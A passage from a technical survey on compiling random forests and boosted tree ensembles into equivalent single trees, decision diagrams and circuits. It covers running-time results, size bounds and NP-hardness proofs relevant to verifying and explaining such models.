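A user with a single question can apply the precondition during the merge, so the program never builds the parts of the model outside the box. Murtovi recommends merging the forest once without a precondition to answer many questions about it, and searching the finished diagram each time.

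Forest GUMP can also check whether two forests always predict the same class. It combines their diagrams into one that returns "true" where the predictions agree and "false" where they differ, then removes the infeasible paths. If only "true" remains, the forests are equivalent; otherwise, each path to "false" describes inputs on which they disagree. Murtovi and colleagues used this check to show exactly where adding a third tree to a forest of two changes its predictions. Developers could use it to confirm that a pruned model still predicts the same classes as the original.

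Equivalent diagrams can have different shapes, so comparing shapes would not be enough to test equivalence. The team merged one forest twice, removing infeasible paths after every addition the first time and only at the end the second time. The two diagrams looked different, but the check proved them equivalent. The Forest GUMP paper describes its diagrams as guaranteed to be minimal. This can't mean that they have the fewest possible nodes, since removing infeasible paths can add a node. Finding the smallest equivalent tree is a separate problem.

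### Building the merged model directly

The 2025 method again merges trees leaf by leaf, without using ADDs. It checks each test before copying it, so it never builds infeasible paths. It also avoids the large intermediate diagrams and the overhead of keeping all tests in a fixed order. Whenever it completes a subtree, it looks for an equal one in a table and reuses it if there is one. Because the result shares subtrees, it is a decision diagram without a fixed order of tests, although Murtovi and colleagues call it a decision tree.

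They tested five versions on forests trained on 19 public datasets. Each forest had 15 to 100 trees of depth at most 4, with 247 to 2,904 nodes in total. They compared these versions with Gossen and Steffen's method, using the rule that stops once the counts have settled the vote. The table gives geometric means over the datasets.

| Version | Speed relative to the ADD method | Size relative to the ADD |
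|---|---|---|
| Basic merge | 7.7 times | 1.39 times |
| Stops when the counts settle the vote | 9.5 times | 1.62 times |
| Also uses the current box to stop earlier | 8.3 times | 1.62 times |
| Uses the box only when it is likely to help | 12.5 times | 1.62 times |
| Also chooses which tree to merge next | 13.6 times | 3.03 times |

The first four versions produce the same model. The basic merge has a lower average size only because it failed to finish one dataset within three hours.

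Checking the box was often slower than counting votes alone, because the program has to search every remaining tree each time it reaches a leaf. The fourth version therefore checks the box only during the first half of the trees, and only when the leading class has at least 70% of the votes so far. The fifth version always picks the tree with the fewest leaves reachable from the current box as the next one to merge. Different branches then merge the trees in different orders and share fewer subtrees, which explains the larger models. The order does not affect a vote count, but in a forest that averages decimal numbers it could change the rounding, so the merged tree's output might differ slightly from the deployed forest's.

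The abstract's claim that the method is "over an order of magnitude faster" is based on the average of 13.6, but results vary widely between datasets. On a thyroid dataset, the time fell from 149 seconds to 0.82. On the ring dataset, it rose from 151 seconds to 3,423, and the merged model had 107 million nodes, compared with 190,706 in the ADD. The abstract also describes the trees as "of comparable size", which fits the fourth version better than the fifth.

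In the dissertation, Murtovi added a step that simplifies each tree before attaching it. The program cuts the tree down to the part that the current box can reach and replaces any test whose two leaves have the same class with a single leaf, so there are fewer leaves at which to attach the remaining trees. The basic merge had not finished on ring after 72 hours, but with this step and the choice of tree order, the merge took 7.4 seconds.

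The best version overall included the new step but kept the trees in their original order. On average it was 20.49 times as fast as the fastest ADD version that always agrees with the forest, and its models were 2.63% smaller. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Distinct tests | Time, ADD | Time, direct merge | Nodes, ADD | Nodes, direct merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
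| xd6 | 9 | 100 | 9 | 0.12 s | 0.02 s | 46 | 65 |
| iris | 4 | 100 | 94 | 0.65 s | 0.05 s | 1,805 | 1,734 |
| phoneme | 5 | 100 | 957 | 549 s | 12 s | 1,495,068 | 954,830 |
| ecoli | 7 | 100 | 379 | 1,090 s | 21 s | 1,134,199 | 848,456 |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 287 | 80 s | 11 s | 200,528 | 340,078 |
| segmentation | 19 | 15 | 148 | 2,236 s | 91 s | 9,177,945 | 8,341,151 |
| twonorm | 29 | 15 | 225 | 2,300 s | 170 s | 9,334,318 | 11,170,913 |

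The number of trees is a poor guide to how hard a forest is to merge. The forest for twonorm has only 15 trees and 465 nodes, yet the merged model has over 11 million nodes. The forest for phoneme has 100 trees and many more distinct tests, but its merged model is less than a tenth of that size. The number of features probably explains the difference. Phoneme has only five, so its trees test the same features repeatedly, and the results of earlier tests often determine those of later ones. This happens less often with twonorm, which has 29 features.

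A model with millions of nodes is too large for a person to read, but a program can search it quickly. Murtovi used the merged models to find minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction. Not counting the time for the merge, this was on average 7,314 times as fast as a method that uses a general logic solver. However, Murtovi could convert only 10 of 21 boosted models in a reasonable time. The forests in these experiments were also shallow. The collision forests that VoTE checked had trees up to 20 levels deep, and these results give no evidence that a program could merge forests of that depth.

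### Compiling forests into circuits

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, replace the forest with one logical circuit for each class. Each circuit uses "and" and "or" to combine simple conditions on the features, and returns true for the inputs that the forest assigns to its class.

For two classes, each tree first becomes a formula that is true when the tree votes for a chosen class. These formulas then go into a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that puts its inputs in order. Each comparator takes two formulas and returns "at least one is true" as its first output and "both are true" as its second, which moves the true values to the front. If three trees vote yes, no and yes, the sorted list is yes, yes, no. The network's second output is true when at least two of the three trees vote yes, so it is the formula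 for the majority vote.

With more than two classes, a class can win without a majority, so the method compares classes in pairs. Suppose class i receives N_i of n votes and class j receives N_j. The network takes the n formulas for "this tree votes for i" and the n formulas for "this tree does not vote for j". The number of true inputs is N_i + (n − N_j), which is at least n exactly when N_i ≥ N_j. The nth output is therefore true if and only if class i has at least as many votes as class j. The circuit for class i joins these outputs with "and", one for each other class. When classes tie for first place, the forest's input is assigned to all of them.

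For n trees and k classes, a class circuit has size on the order of C + n·k·(log n)², where C is the total size of the formulas for the individual trees. The circuit grows only slightly faster than the number of trees, whereas a merged tree can grow exponentially. It stays small because building it doesn't require working out which leaves can occur together. Computing its value for one input is quick, but checking whether any input in a region makes it true can still require a long search.

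Ji and Darwiche therefore also build the circuits in a form that makes such questions easier. They represent each tree as a decision graph, or decision diagram, and combine the graphs at every comparator. Along each path they record which values of each feature are still possible and remove branches that contradict them, much as leaf-by-leaf merging deletes tests whose outcomes are already decided. They have no useful bound on the work this step takes, and they acknowledge that it takes more than the usual method of passing a single question to a logic solver.

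In return, the program can answer many questions about a decision. For a given input, it can compute the "complete reason" in time proportional to the size of the decision graphs. The complete reason is a condition, built from the input's own feature values, that is necessary and sufficient for the decision. In an example with a single tree, the classifier flags a patient as susceptible to a disease. She is at least 55 years old, has blood type A and is overweight. The complete reason is that she is at least 55 and either has blood type A or is overweight.

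The program can also find the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the decision, and list every way to reverse it with that many changes. Ji and Darwiche call this number the robustness of the decision. The patient's decision has a robustness of one, because a lower age alone would reverse it. Unlike the margin ε used earlier, robustness puts no limit on how far a feature may move. In the example forest, both features of an input at (2, 2) must change before the output reaches 5, while only x2 must change for an input at (5, 2).

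## How small can the equivalent tree be made?

Leaf-by-leaf merging produces an equivalent tree, but its size depends on the order of the tests. Suppose we only need to know whether the example forest's output is at least 3. The answer is yes in the upper half of the square and in the middle strip of the lower half. A tree that tests x1 first, as a merge in the order T1, T2, T3 does, needs five leaves because it has to test x2 separately on the left and on the right. A tree that starts with x2 ≤ 5 needs only four, one for the upper half and one for each of the three strips in the lower half. No tree can have fewer, because the two "no" cells are separated by a "yes" cell and need a leaf each, while the "yes" cells do not form a box and need at least two.

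In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer search for the smallest equivalent tree. They measure size by depth (the number of tests on the longest path), by the number of leaves, or by both, minimizing depth first and then the number of leaves at that depth. The problem is NP-hard under all three measures, but their algorithm always finds an optimal tree if it has time to finish. For verification, the number of leaves matters more than the depth because it determines how much computation a range check takes.

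### The recursion

The new tree only needs thresholds that the forest already uses, because the forest's output cannot change anywhere else. Every node of the new tree therefore covers a block of whole cells. Let D(R) be the least depth of a tree that reproduces the forest on a block R. If the forest returns the same value throughout R, one leaf is enough and D(R) = 0. Otherwise the tree has to cut R into two smaller blocks, R1 and R2, at one of the thresholds:

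D(R) = min over all cuts of ( 1 + max( D(R1), D(R2) ) ).

The 1 counts the new test, and the maximum appears because the longer branch determines the depth. For the fewest leaves, L(R), the recursion starts from L(R) = 1 on a uniform block and adds the two sides:

L(R) = min over all cuts of ( L(R1) + L(R2) ).

Many sequences of cuts lead to the same block, so the algorithm uses dynamic programming, storing the answer for each block and reusing it. The example forest has 18 blocks, because there are six ways to choose neighbouring strips and three ways to choose rows.

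| Block in the example forest | Number of such blocks | Least depth | Fewest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Two neighbouring cells | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| All three strips, one row | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Two neighbouring strips, both rows | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The whole square | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The whole square has three possible first cuts. Cutting at x1 ≤ 4 leaves one strip of depth 1 and a pair of strips of depth 2, so the total depth is 1 + 2 = 3. The cut at x1 ≤ 6 is its mirror image. Cutting at x2 ≤ 5 leaves two rows of depth 2, again giving 3. All three cuts also give six leaves, so the equivalent tree given at the start was already as small as possible.

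The algorithm also has to recognize uniform blocks. Evaluating the forest on every cell would be slow, so the algorithm reuses its answers for smaller blocks. If both sides of a cut are uniform, the whole block is uniform exactly when the forest returns the same value in the lowest and highest corner cells, since each side contains one of those corners.

### Two properties that shorten the search

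A block never needs a deeper tree than a larger block that contains it. The best tree for the larger block also works on the smaller one, and deleting any test whose result is already certain there cannot make the tree deeper.

This gives the algorithm a lower bound on depth as it works. If one side of any cut needs depth 5, the whole block needs at least depth 5, whichever cut comes first in the final tree. Once the algorithm finds a cut that achieves the lower bound, it can stop trying others.

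The same property allows a binary search for the best threshold on a feature. Moving the threshold to the right enlarges the left side and shrinks the right side, so the depth of the left side never falls and the depth of the right side never rises. Suppose that at some threshold the left side needs depth 6 and the right side depth 4. Every threshold further to the right also needs a depth of at least 6 on the left, so the algorithm can discard them all. If the right side is deeper, it discards the thresholds to the left. With 63 possible thresholds on a feature, it needs to try at most six.

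Binary search does not work when the aim is to minimize leaves. A larger left side still needs at least as many leaves as a smaller one, but the total is now the sum of the leaves on both sides, which may rise or fall as the cut moves. The algorithm therefore has to consider every threshold, which makes minimizing leaves the harder search, even though it gives the more useful tree for verification.

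### Limits on depth and size

The shallowest equivalent tree is at most as deep as the depths of the forest's trees added together. Attaching each tree to the leaves of the previous one stays within this bound, since the longest possible path follows the longest path of each tree in turn. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer prove that some forests need the full sum, so the bound is tight.

The example forest is one of them. Its three trees have depth 1, so the bound is 3. The forest returns 2 in two cells and 3 in two others, but the middle strip separates the cells in each pair, so any leaf box containing both would also contain a cell with a different output. Each of the six cells therefore needs its own leaf. A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, so depth 3 is necessary.

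Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles*, study the number of tests instead. If a forest has ℓ trees with at most s tests each, a single tree with (s + 1)^ℓ − 1 tests can always replace it. Leaf-by-leaf merging produces a tree of this size if nothing is deleted, because a tree with s tests has s + 1 leaves.

They also construct a dataset for which exponential growth is unavoidable. Each sample has ℓ features with whole-number values from 1 to s + 1, where ℓ and s are odd. Tree i tests only feature i and votes "blue" if the value is even and "red" if it is odd. The dataset contains only samples on which the vote is decided by a majority of one.

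Now consider a leaf of a single tree that classifies all these samples correctly, and suppose the leaf is blue. If two of its samples had different values for a feature that is even in the first one, there would be a sample between them, one step away from the smaller value, with an odd value for that feature. That sample would lie in the same leaf box, but changing one vote turns the majority red. All samples in the leaf must therefore agree on every feature that is even in any of them. They can differ only in the remaining (ℓ − 1)/2 features, so each leaf holds few samples and the tree needs many leaves. The resulting minimum number of tests is

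(s + 1)^ℓ / ( ℓ · ((s + 1)/2)^((ℓ − 1)/2) ) − 1.

With nine trees of seven tests each, the forest has 63 tests, while a single tree needs more than 58,000. The upper bound is about 134 million, and Komusiewicz and colleagues suspect that the true minimum is closer to it than their proof shows. The lower bound holds even if the tree only has to match the forest on the listed samples, so matching it on every possible input takes at least as many tests.

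Sharing subtrees avoids the growth in this case. Because the trees use different features, a merged diagram only has to track how many trees so far have voted blue. It needs one copy of the first tree, at most two of the second, at most three of the third and so on. For nine trees, that makes at most 45 copies of seven tests each, or 315 tests. Vidal and Ferry note more generally that decision diagrams can compactly represent conditions on counts for which a tree would need exponentially many leaves.

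### Results on six datasets

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer tested their algorithm on six datasets, including medical records, credit applications and measurements of pulsars. They divided each dataset into ten parts and trained ten forests, leaving out a different part each time for testing. Each forest had ten trees of depth at most 3, so it had at most 80 leaves. The table gives averages over the ten forests.

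| Dataset | Samples | Features | Depth when minimizing depth | Leaves when minimizing depth | Depth when minimizing leaves | Leaves when minimizing leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-Cancer | 683 | 9 | 12.5 | 2,279.4 | 18.0 | 890.1 |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 8.9 | 119.9 | 8.9 | 37.1 |
| FICO | 10,459 | 17 | 8.6 | 71.3 | 8.6 | 39.2 |
| HTRU2 | 17,898 | 8 | 6.0 | 20.2 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| Pima-Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 9.6 | 460.1 | 15.0 | 169.7 |
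| Seeds | 210 | 7 | 10.2 | 450.9 | 13.8 | 214.6 |

These trees are far smaller than the worst case allows. Ten trees of depth 3 have up to 8^10, or about a billion, path combinations, and the equivalent tree could be up to 30 levels deep. On HTRU2, a tree with 12 leaves reproduces a forest that may have as many as 80. The abstract describes the resulting classifiers as "typically simpler and more interpretable", which fits three of the six datasets. The Breast-Cancer tree has 890 leaves, too many for a person to read at a glance, although a program can check them almost instantly.

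Minimizing depth alone produces many unnecessary leaves, because the recursion depends only on the deeper side of each cut, so the other side can have more leaves than it needs. Choosing the tree with the fewest leaves among those of minimum depth removes most of these unnecessary leaves. On Breast-Cancer, this reduces the number of leaves from 2,279.4 to 1,042.3. Allowing the depth to increase from 12.5 to 18.0 removes only about 150 more.

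The three datasets with thousands of samples have the smallest trees, and the three with fewer than 800 samples have the largest. The running times followed a similar pattern. When Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer varied the number of samples, the search ran faster with more training data. They explain that trees trained on more data are more alike, so the forest has fewer distinct thresholds and the algorithm has fewer blocks to consider. Running time grew exponentially with the number of features, which had the strongest effect, and depended much less on the number of trees.

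The forests in these experiments were classifiers, so the new trees store only the winning class. A forest that averages numbers generally needs a tree with more leaves, but someone checking only one limit can replace the outputs with yes or no, for whether they meet the limit, before the search. This reduced the example forest's tree from six leaves to four.

### Giving up minimality

For forests too large for the exact search, *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* offers a heuristic that builds the tree from the root down. The heuristic chooses each split without solving the problem for every smaller block, so it avoids most of the recursion's computation. But it cannot undo a poor choice near the root, so the tree may be larger than necessary.

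The heuristic also needs a test for when to stop splitting a region. The program uses an integer-programming solver to search the region for an input that the forest assigns to another class. If the solver finds one, the program splits the region further. If the solver proves that none exists, the region becomes a leaf.

The solver has then proved that the forest is constant in every leaf's region, so the finished tree agrees with the forest everywhere, even if the heuristic chose poor splits. Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, describe the method's result as guaranteed to be faithful but not necessarily minimal. This is acceptable for verification because a larger tree takes longer to search but gives equally valid bounds. However, the solver may need a long time for each region, because proving that the forest is constant there is itself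 a verification problem.

### Removing splits that no sample uses

An equivalent tree has to reproduce the forest even where there are no data. The smallest equivalent tree for the Breast-Cancer forests had 890 leaves, but each forest had only about 615 training samples. Hundreds of the tree's leaves must therefore cover regions that contain no training samples.

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer remove such regions in a separate step called post-pruning. Starting at the bottom of the tree, a program checks whether training samples reach both sides of each split. If one side is empty, it deletes the split and keeps the other side. They apply this step to the trees that minimize depth.

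| Dataset | Leaves before | Leaves after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-Cancer | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| COMPAS | 119.9 | 31.2 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| FICO | 71.3 | 15.8 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| HTRU2 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Pima-Diabetes | 460.1 | 79.0 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Seeds | 450.9 | 21.5 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Average | 567.0 | 32.8 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

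On average, post-pruning removes about 94% of the leaves and hardly changes the accuracy. Every training sample still reaches the leaf it reached before, so the pruned tree agrees with the forest on all the training data. Only new inputs that fall into a deleted region can receive a different class, and the test sets contained few such inputs. Di Teodoro and her co-authors note that it is still unclear how these regions affect a forest's ability to generalize.

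The pruned tree is no longer equivalent to the forest. If no training sample lay in the middle strip of the running example, post-pruning would delete the leaves that return 4 and 5, and the tree would return only 2 or 3, like the distilled tree described earlier.

### Later rebuilt trees

Several later methods give up equivalence from the start to keep the tree small. *Approximate Born Again tree ensembles* (Suknaic, 2021), a master's thesis that Vidal co-advised, looks for a tree that approximates the ensemble. *PnT* (Cohen-Shapira and Rokach) also builds a single born-again tree, but by distillation.

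Di Teodoro and colleagues also look for an optimal tree, but by a different criterion. Their method, MIRET, sets the maximum depth to that of the ensemble's trees and uses integer programming to find the tree that best reproduces the ensemble's predictions on a set of samples. It handles two-class classifiers. To make up for the limited depth, each split may combine several features, for example by testing whether 2·x1 + x2 is at most 12.

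The optimization also penalizes features that the ensemble seldom uses, and it forces two samples into the same leaf if their proximity exceeds a chosen value. The proximity of two samples is the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. In the example forest, the inputs (2, 2) and (5, 2) have a proximity of two thirds, since only T1 separates them.

In tests on public datasets, Di Teodoro and colleagues obtained shallow trees that approximated the ensembles well. "Optimal" here means optimal for the chosen samples and depth, and the tree may disagree with the ensemble on any other input. Its leaf regions can also have sloping edges, so the simple checks on leaf boxes described earlier do not apply.

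### Are larger forests within reach?

Murtovi and colleagues have merged some larger forests, with up to ten times as many trees as those in the born-again experiments, into equivalent single models. They do not claim that these models are as small as possible. Because branches within each model can share subtrees, the node counts are not comparable with the leaf counts above. The published evidence on provably smallest trees still comes mainly from forests of about ten trees.

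Much of the recent work on exact compression keeps several trees and tries to reduce their number. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Emine and colleagues (2025) that reweights the trees in an ensemble and drops those with zero weight. The new ensemble must predict the same class as the original on every input. Since nobody can list all inputs, the method starts with a few, finds weights that preserve the predictions on them, and then searches for an input on which the two ensembles disagree. It adds this input to the list and repeats until it can prove that no disagreement remains.

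This method can only choose among existing trees. *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) first adds new trees that make more of the old ones redundant. In the example forest, T1 and T2 both test x1, and their sum is 6 on the left, 12 in the middle and 6 on the right. One new tree with three leaves can return this sum, which leaves two trees instead of three. Interval addition on these two trees gives a total between 6 and 15, and dividing by 3 gives the exact range [2, 5]. Interval addition could not find this range for the original forest.

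PACE finds new trees by solving a simplified problem that minimizes the total weight of the trees instead of their number. The solution shows which inputs most limit further reductions in weight, and PACE trains a new tree that concentrates on those inputs. If an exact search finds no tree that would lower the total weight, the first phase ends and the second removes as many trees as it can. Akkerman and colleagues also allow a faster, approximate search, which may miss useful trees but does not affect the agreement between the two ensembles.

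The user can also limit where the two ensembles must agree. One setting excludes inputs where the original ensemble's top class leads by only a small margin, and another excludes inputs unlike the data. With both at zero, the ensembles must agree on every input. Higher settings can let the program remove more trees, but proofs about the smaller ensemble then apply to the original only on inputs where the two must agree. Even there, only proofs about the predicted class carry over, because the new weights can change the class scores.

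Akkerman and colleagues report stronger compression than earlier methods achieved. They list robustness verification among the tasks that large ensembles make difficult, and a smaller ensemble should make it easier. But the smaller ensemble still isn't a list of leaf boxes with one output each, so a verifier has to work out which leaves of the remaining trees can occur together.

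## How fast does the cost of exact conversion and bounding grow?

Exact methods run in polynomial time if either the number of trees or the number of features stays fixed. When both can grow, no exact method can run in polynomial time on every forest unless P = NP. Conversion can also produce an exponentially large tree, even when the forest's output bounds are easy to find.

### Leaves, path combinations, cells and blocks

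Suppose a forest has B trees of depth d on p features, and its trees use h_j distinct thresholds on feature j. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so interval addition, which visits each leaf once, needs at most B·2^d visits. Ten trees of depth 3 need at most 80 visits.

An exact method has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. There are up to 2^(dB) combinations, or about 1.07 billion for the same ten trees. Adding an eleventh tree would multiply this number by 8, and adding a fourth level to all ten trees would multiply it by 1,024.

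The cells depend on the thresholds instead. On feature j, the thresholds create h_j + 1 intervals, and a cell consists of one interval from each feature:

cells = (h_1 + 1) · (h_2 + 1) · … · (h_p + 1).

The search for the smallest equivalent tree works on blocks of neighbouring cells. A block covers a run of consecutive intervals on each feature, and h_j + 1 intervals contain (h_j + 1)(h_j + 2)/2 such runs. The number of blocks is therefore

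blocks = (h_1 + 1)(h_1 + 2)/2 · … · (h_p + 1)(h_p + 2)/2.

For the example forest, the two formulas give the 6 cells and 18 blocks counted earlier. According to *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, binary search finds the shallowest tree in time at most proportional to the number of blocks times (log h_1 + … + log h_p). Binary search doesn't work for finding the tree with the fewest leaves, so the sum becomes (h_1 + … + h_p).

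Let m be the total number of thresholds, h_1 + … + h_p. The factors in the formula for cells add up to m + p. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are all equal, so

cells ≤ (m/p + 1)^p.

Each tree has at most 2^d − 1 tests, so m is at most B(2^d − 1). If p is fixed, the bound is a polynomial of degree p in the number of trees, and doubling the number of trees multiplies the bound by at most 2^p. If p grows, the number of cells can grow exponentially, because each feature the forest tests at least doubles it. The table assumes ten trees of depth 3 whose 70 tests all use different thresholds and are spread evenly over the features.

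| Features | Thresholds per feature | Cells | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 1,296 | 443,556 |
| 5 | 14 | 759,375 | 24.9 billion |
| 10 | 7 | 1.07 billion | 3.7 × 10^15 |
| 35 | 2 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 70 | 1 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^33 |

Every feasible path combination contains at least one cell, and no cell belongs to two combinations, so there can't be more feasible combinations than cells. With two features, at most 1,296 of the 1.07 billion combinations are feasible. With 70 features, there are more cells than path combinations, so the cell count doesn't give a useful limit.

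Coarse data also limit the number of cells. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer divided each continuous feature into ten levels before training, which leaves at most nine useful thresholds per feature. A forest with p features therefore has at most 10^p cells, however many trees it has. This probably helps explain why their running times depended much more on the number of features than on the number of trees.

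### A fixed number of trees or features

Chen and colleagues prove a similar pair of limits for exact robustness checks. If each tree has at most n leaves, the time is at most proportional to the smaller of

n^B and (2Bn)^p.

The first expression counts path combinations. The second comes from a theorem about how many groups of mutually overlapping boxes can exist in p dimensions. The theorem applies because if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point, which isn't true of discs. For 100 trees with 1,000 leaves each and two features, the first expression is 10^300 and the second is 40 billion.

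The expression n^B also limits the number of leaves in the tree that Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) build in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*. They merge a voting forest into this tree leaf by leaf, then use it to find explanations of the forest's predictions. This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, but the number of trees, B, is in the exponent. Doubling the number of leaves per tree multiplies the limit by 8 for three trees and by 1,024 for ten.

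A better method would have a running time equal to some function of B multiplied by a fixed power of the forest's size. Doubling the size of the trees would then multiply the running time by about the same factor in a forest of ten as in a forest of three. Ordyniak and colleagues give strong evidence against such a method for one explanation problem, finding a minimal set of features whose values guarantee a prediction. They prove that the problem is co-W[1]-hard in the number of trees, so such a method would contradict a widely held assumption in complexity theory, much as a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would.

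This result also applies to verification. A program can find a minimal set of features by dropping one at a time and checking whether the forest still gives the same prediction for every input that shares the remaining values. Each check is a verification problem on a box, so if the checks had the better kind of running time, the whole search would too.

Ordyniak and colleagues find such a method for forests that meet a further condition. With two classes, it works if the forest has few trees and every tree has few leaves of its rarer class, even if the tree has many leaves of the other class.

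*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports a similar difference between single trees and ensembles. Finding the smallest number of features that must change to alter a prediction takes polynomial time for a single tree and is NP-complete for an ensemble, though it can become tractable again when the number of trees is fixed. Fixing the number of models doesn't help in the same way with linear models, since explanation problems are already intractable for an ensemble of two.

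### Why exact bounding is NP-hard

The standard hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false values for its variables. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP.

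Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn such a formula into a tree ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes a small tree with one test for each of the clause's three variables. A clause is false only if all three of its parts are false, so exactly one of the tree's four leaves stands for a false clause.

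For a forest that averages, let that leaf return 0 and the other three return 1. With k clauses, the forest's output is

f(x) = (number of clauses that x makes true) / k.

The output is 1 exactly when x makes the formula true, so the forest's maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/k if it isn't. Building the forest takes time proportional to the length of the formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for exact output bounds would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which makes exact bounding NP-hard.

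Take the formula

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x4) and (x1 or not x3 or not x4).

If all four variables are false, only the first clause fails, and the forest returns 2/3. If x1 and x4 are true and the others are false, every clause holds, and the forest returns 1. Interval addition gives [0, 1] for this forest, but it would also give [0, 1] for an unsatisfiable formula, because each tree can return 1 on its own.

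The trees in this proof have depth 3, so keeping trees shallow doesn't guarantee that exact bounding will be fast. Exact bounding is NP-hard even with trees of depth 2, because finding the largest number of two-literal clauses that can be true at once is NP-hard.

Kantchelian and colleagues used different leaf values, which suit classifiers that add up scores. The leaf for a false clause returns −k and the others return 1, so a single false clause makes the sum negative. Deciding whether the ensemble ever returns a positive score is then NP-complete. Finding the nearest input with a different class is at least as hard, because it requires deciding whether such an input exists.

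The idea extends to other properties. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether an ensemble has a "glitch", a place where a small change in the input makes the output swing abruptly and back again. The proof uses two trees of depth at most 4 for each clause.

### Why conversion is also NP-hard

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer adapt the reduction to forests that vote. The k clause trees vote "true" or "false", and k − 1 added single-leaf trees always vote "false". "True" needs k of the 2k − 1 votes, so it wins only if every clause is true.

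If the formula is unsatisfiable, this forest returns "false" for every input, and its smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf. If the formula is satisfiable, every equivalent tree has at least one "true" leaf. Finding the smallest equivalent tree therefore solves 3-SAT. The proof covers depth, the number of leaves, and any other size measure that cannot decrease when the tree gains a node.

The same forest shows that checking equivalence is hard even when the proposed tree has only one leaf. To confirm that the single leaf "false" is equivalent to the forest, a program must prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. Proving that a forest is constant over a region, as the born-again heuristic does for every leaf, is hard for the same reason.

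Leaf-by-leaf merging needs no such check, because each step preserves the forest's outputs. Its running time can still be exponential.

*Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) uses the reduction to show that pruning an ensemble as far as possible without changing its predictions is NP-hard. It also shows that the repeated search for disagreements, described earlier for reweighted ensembles, must end. Each new input rules out further disagreement in one path combination, so the number of combinations, the product of the trees' leaf counts, limits the number of rounds.

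### Small forests that need huge trees

The results from 3-SAT assume that P and NP differ. The construction by Komusiewicz and colleagues shows, without any such assumption, that some small forests can't be converted into a small equivalent tree. This can happen even when the output bounds are easy to compute.

Suppose a forest has n trees and n features with values 0 or 1, where n is odd. Tree i tests only feature x_i, voting "yes" if it is 1 and "no" otherwise, and the majority decides. Over a box, the minimum number of "yes" votes is the number of features fixed at 1, and the maximum is that number plus the number of free features. Adding the trees' individual intervals gives these exact bounds because no two trees test the same feature.

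An equivalent tree needs many leaves. Let q = (n + 1)/2, the number of votes needed to win. An input with exactly q ones must reach a leaf labeled "yes", and the path to that leaf must test every feature that equals 1. If the path skipped one, changing that feature to 0 would turn the majority to "no" but leave the input in the same leaf.

All inputs in the leaf therefore have ones in the same q positions, and only one of them has no other ones. Any two inputs with exactly q ones must end in different leaves. There are C(n, q) such inputs, where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q of n features, so the tree has at least C(n, q) "yes" leaves. The same argument for inputs with exactly q zeros gives as many "no" leaves:

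leaves ≥ 2 · C(n, (n + 1)/2).

A tree that tests the features in order and stops once one side has q votes has exactly this many leaves, so the bound can't be improved.

A decision diagram again avoids this growth by keeping counts, this time of the ones and zeros seen so far. While the vote is undecided, each count is between 0 and q − 1, so the diagram has q² tests in all.

| Trees | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest tree | Tests in the diagram |
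|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 22 | 924 | 36 |
| 21 | 42 | 705,432 | 121 |
| 31 | 62 | 601,080,390 | 256 |
| 101 | 202 | 4.0 × 10^29 | 2,601 |

If the forest returns the average vote instead of the winner, the single tree is even larger. Changing any feature changes the average, so every leaf must fix all n features and the tree needs 2^n leaves. For a forest of 11 trees, the single tree needs 2,048 leaves, while a diagram needs 66 tests and 12 end values.

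Exact bounding is easy for every forest of one-test trees. A program can first add up the trees that test the same feature, such as T1 and T2 in the example forest. Each combined tree then tests a different feature, so interval addition gives the exact range over any box. The problem can be hard for regions that are not boxes. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that checking robustness is NP-hard, even for one-test trees on separate features, if an attacker can divide a limited total change among the features.

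### Using fewer but larger trees

A forest can also have a number of trees between the 101 small ones and the single huge one in the last row of the table. Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2024), in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees*, study how large the trees must become as their number falls. Their forests vote between two classes and test features with values 0 or 1.

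They cite a lower bound that So Kumano and Akutsu published in 2022. A forest of T trees that computes the majority of n features needs a number of nodes at least on the order of

(2^n / √n)^(2/(T + 1)).

For a single tree, this grows at the same rate as the exact count above. For 101 features, the expression is about 5 × 10^14 for three trees and 760,000 for nine, leaving out a constant factor.

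Akutsu and colleagues show that removing only a few trees requires much less growth in the size of the remaining trees. For any fixed c, a forest of n − 2c trees can compute the majority of n features with on the order of n^(c+1) nodes per tree.

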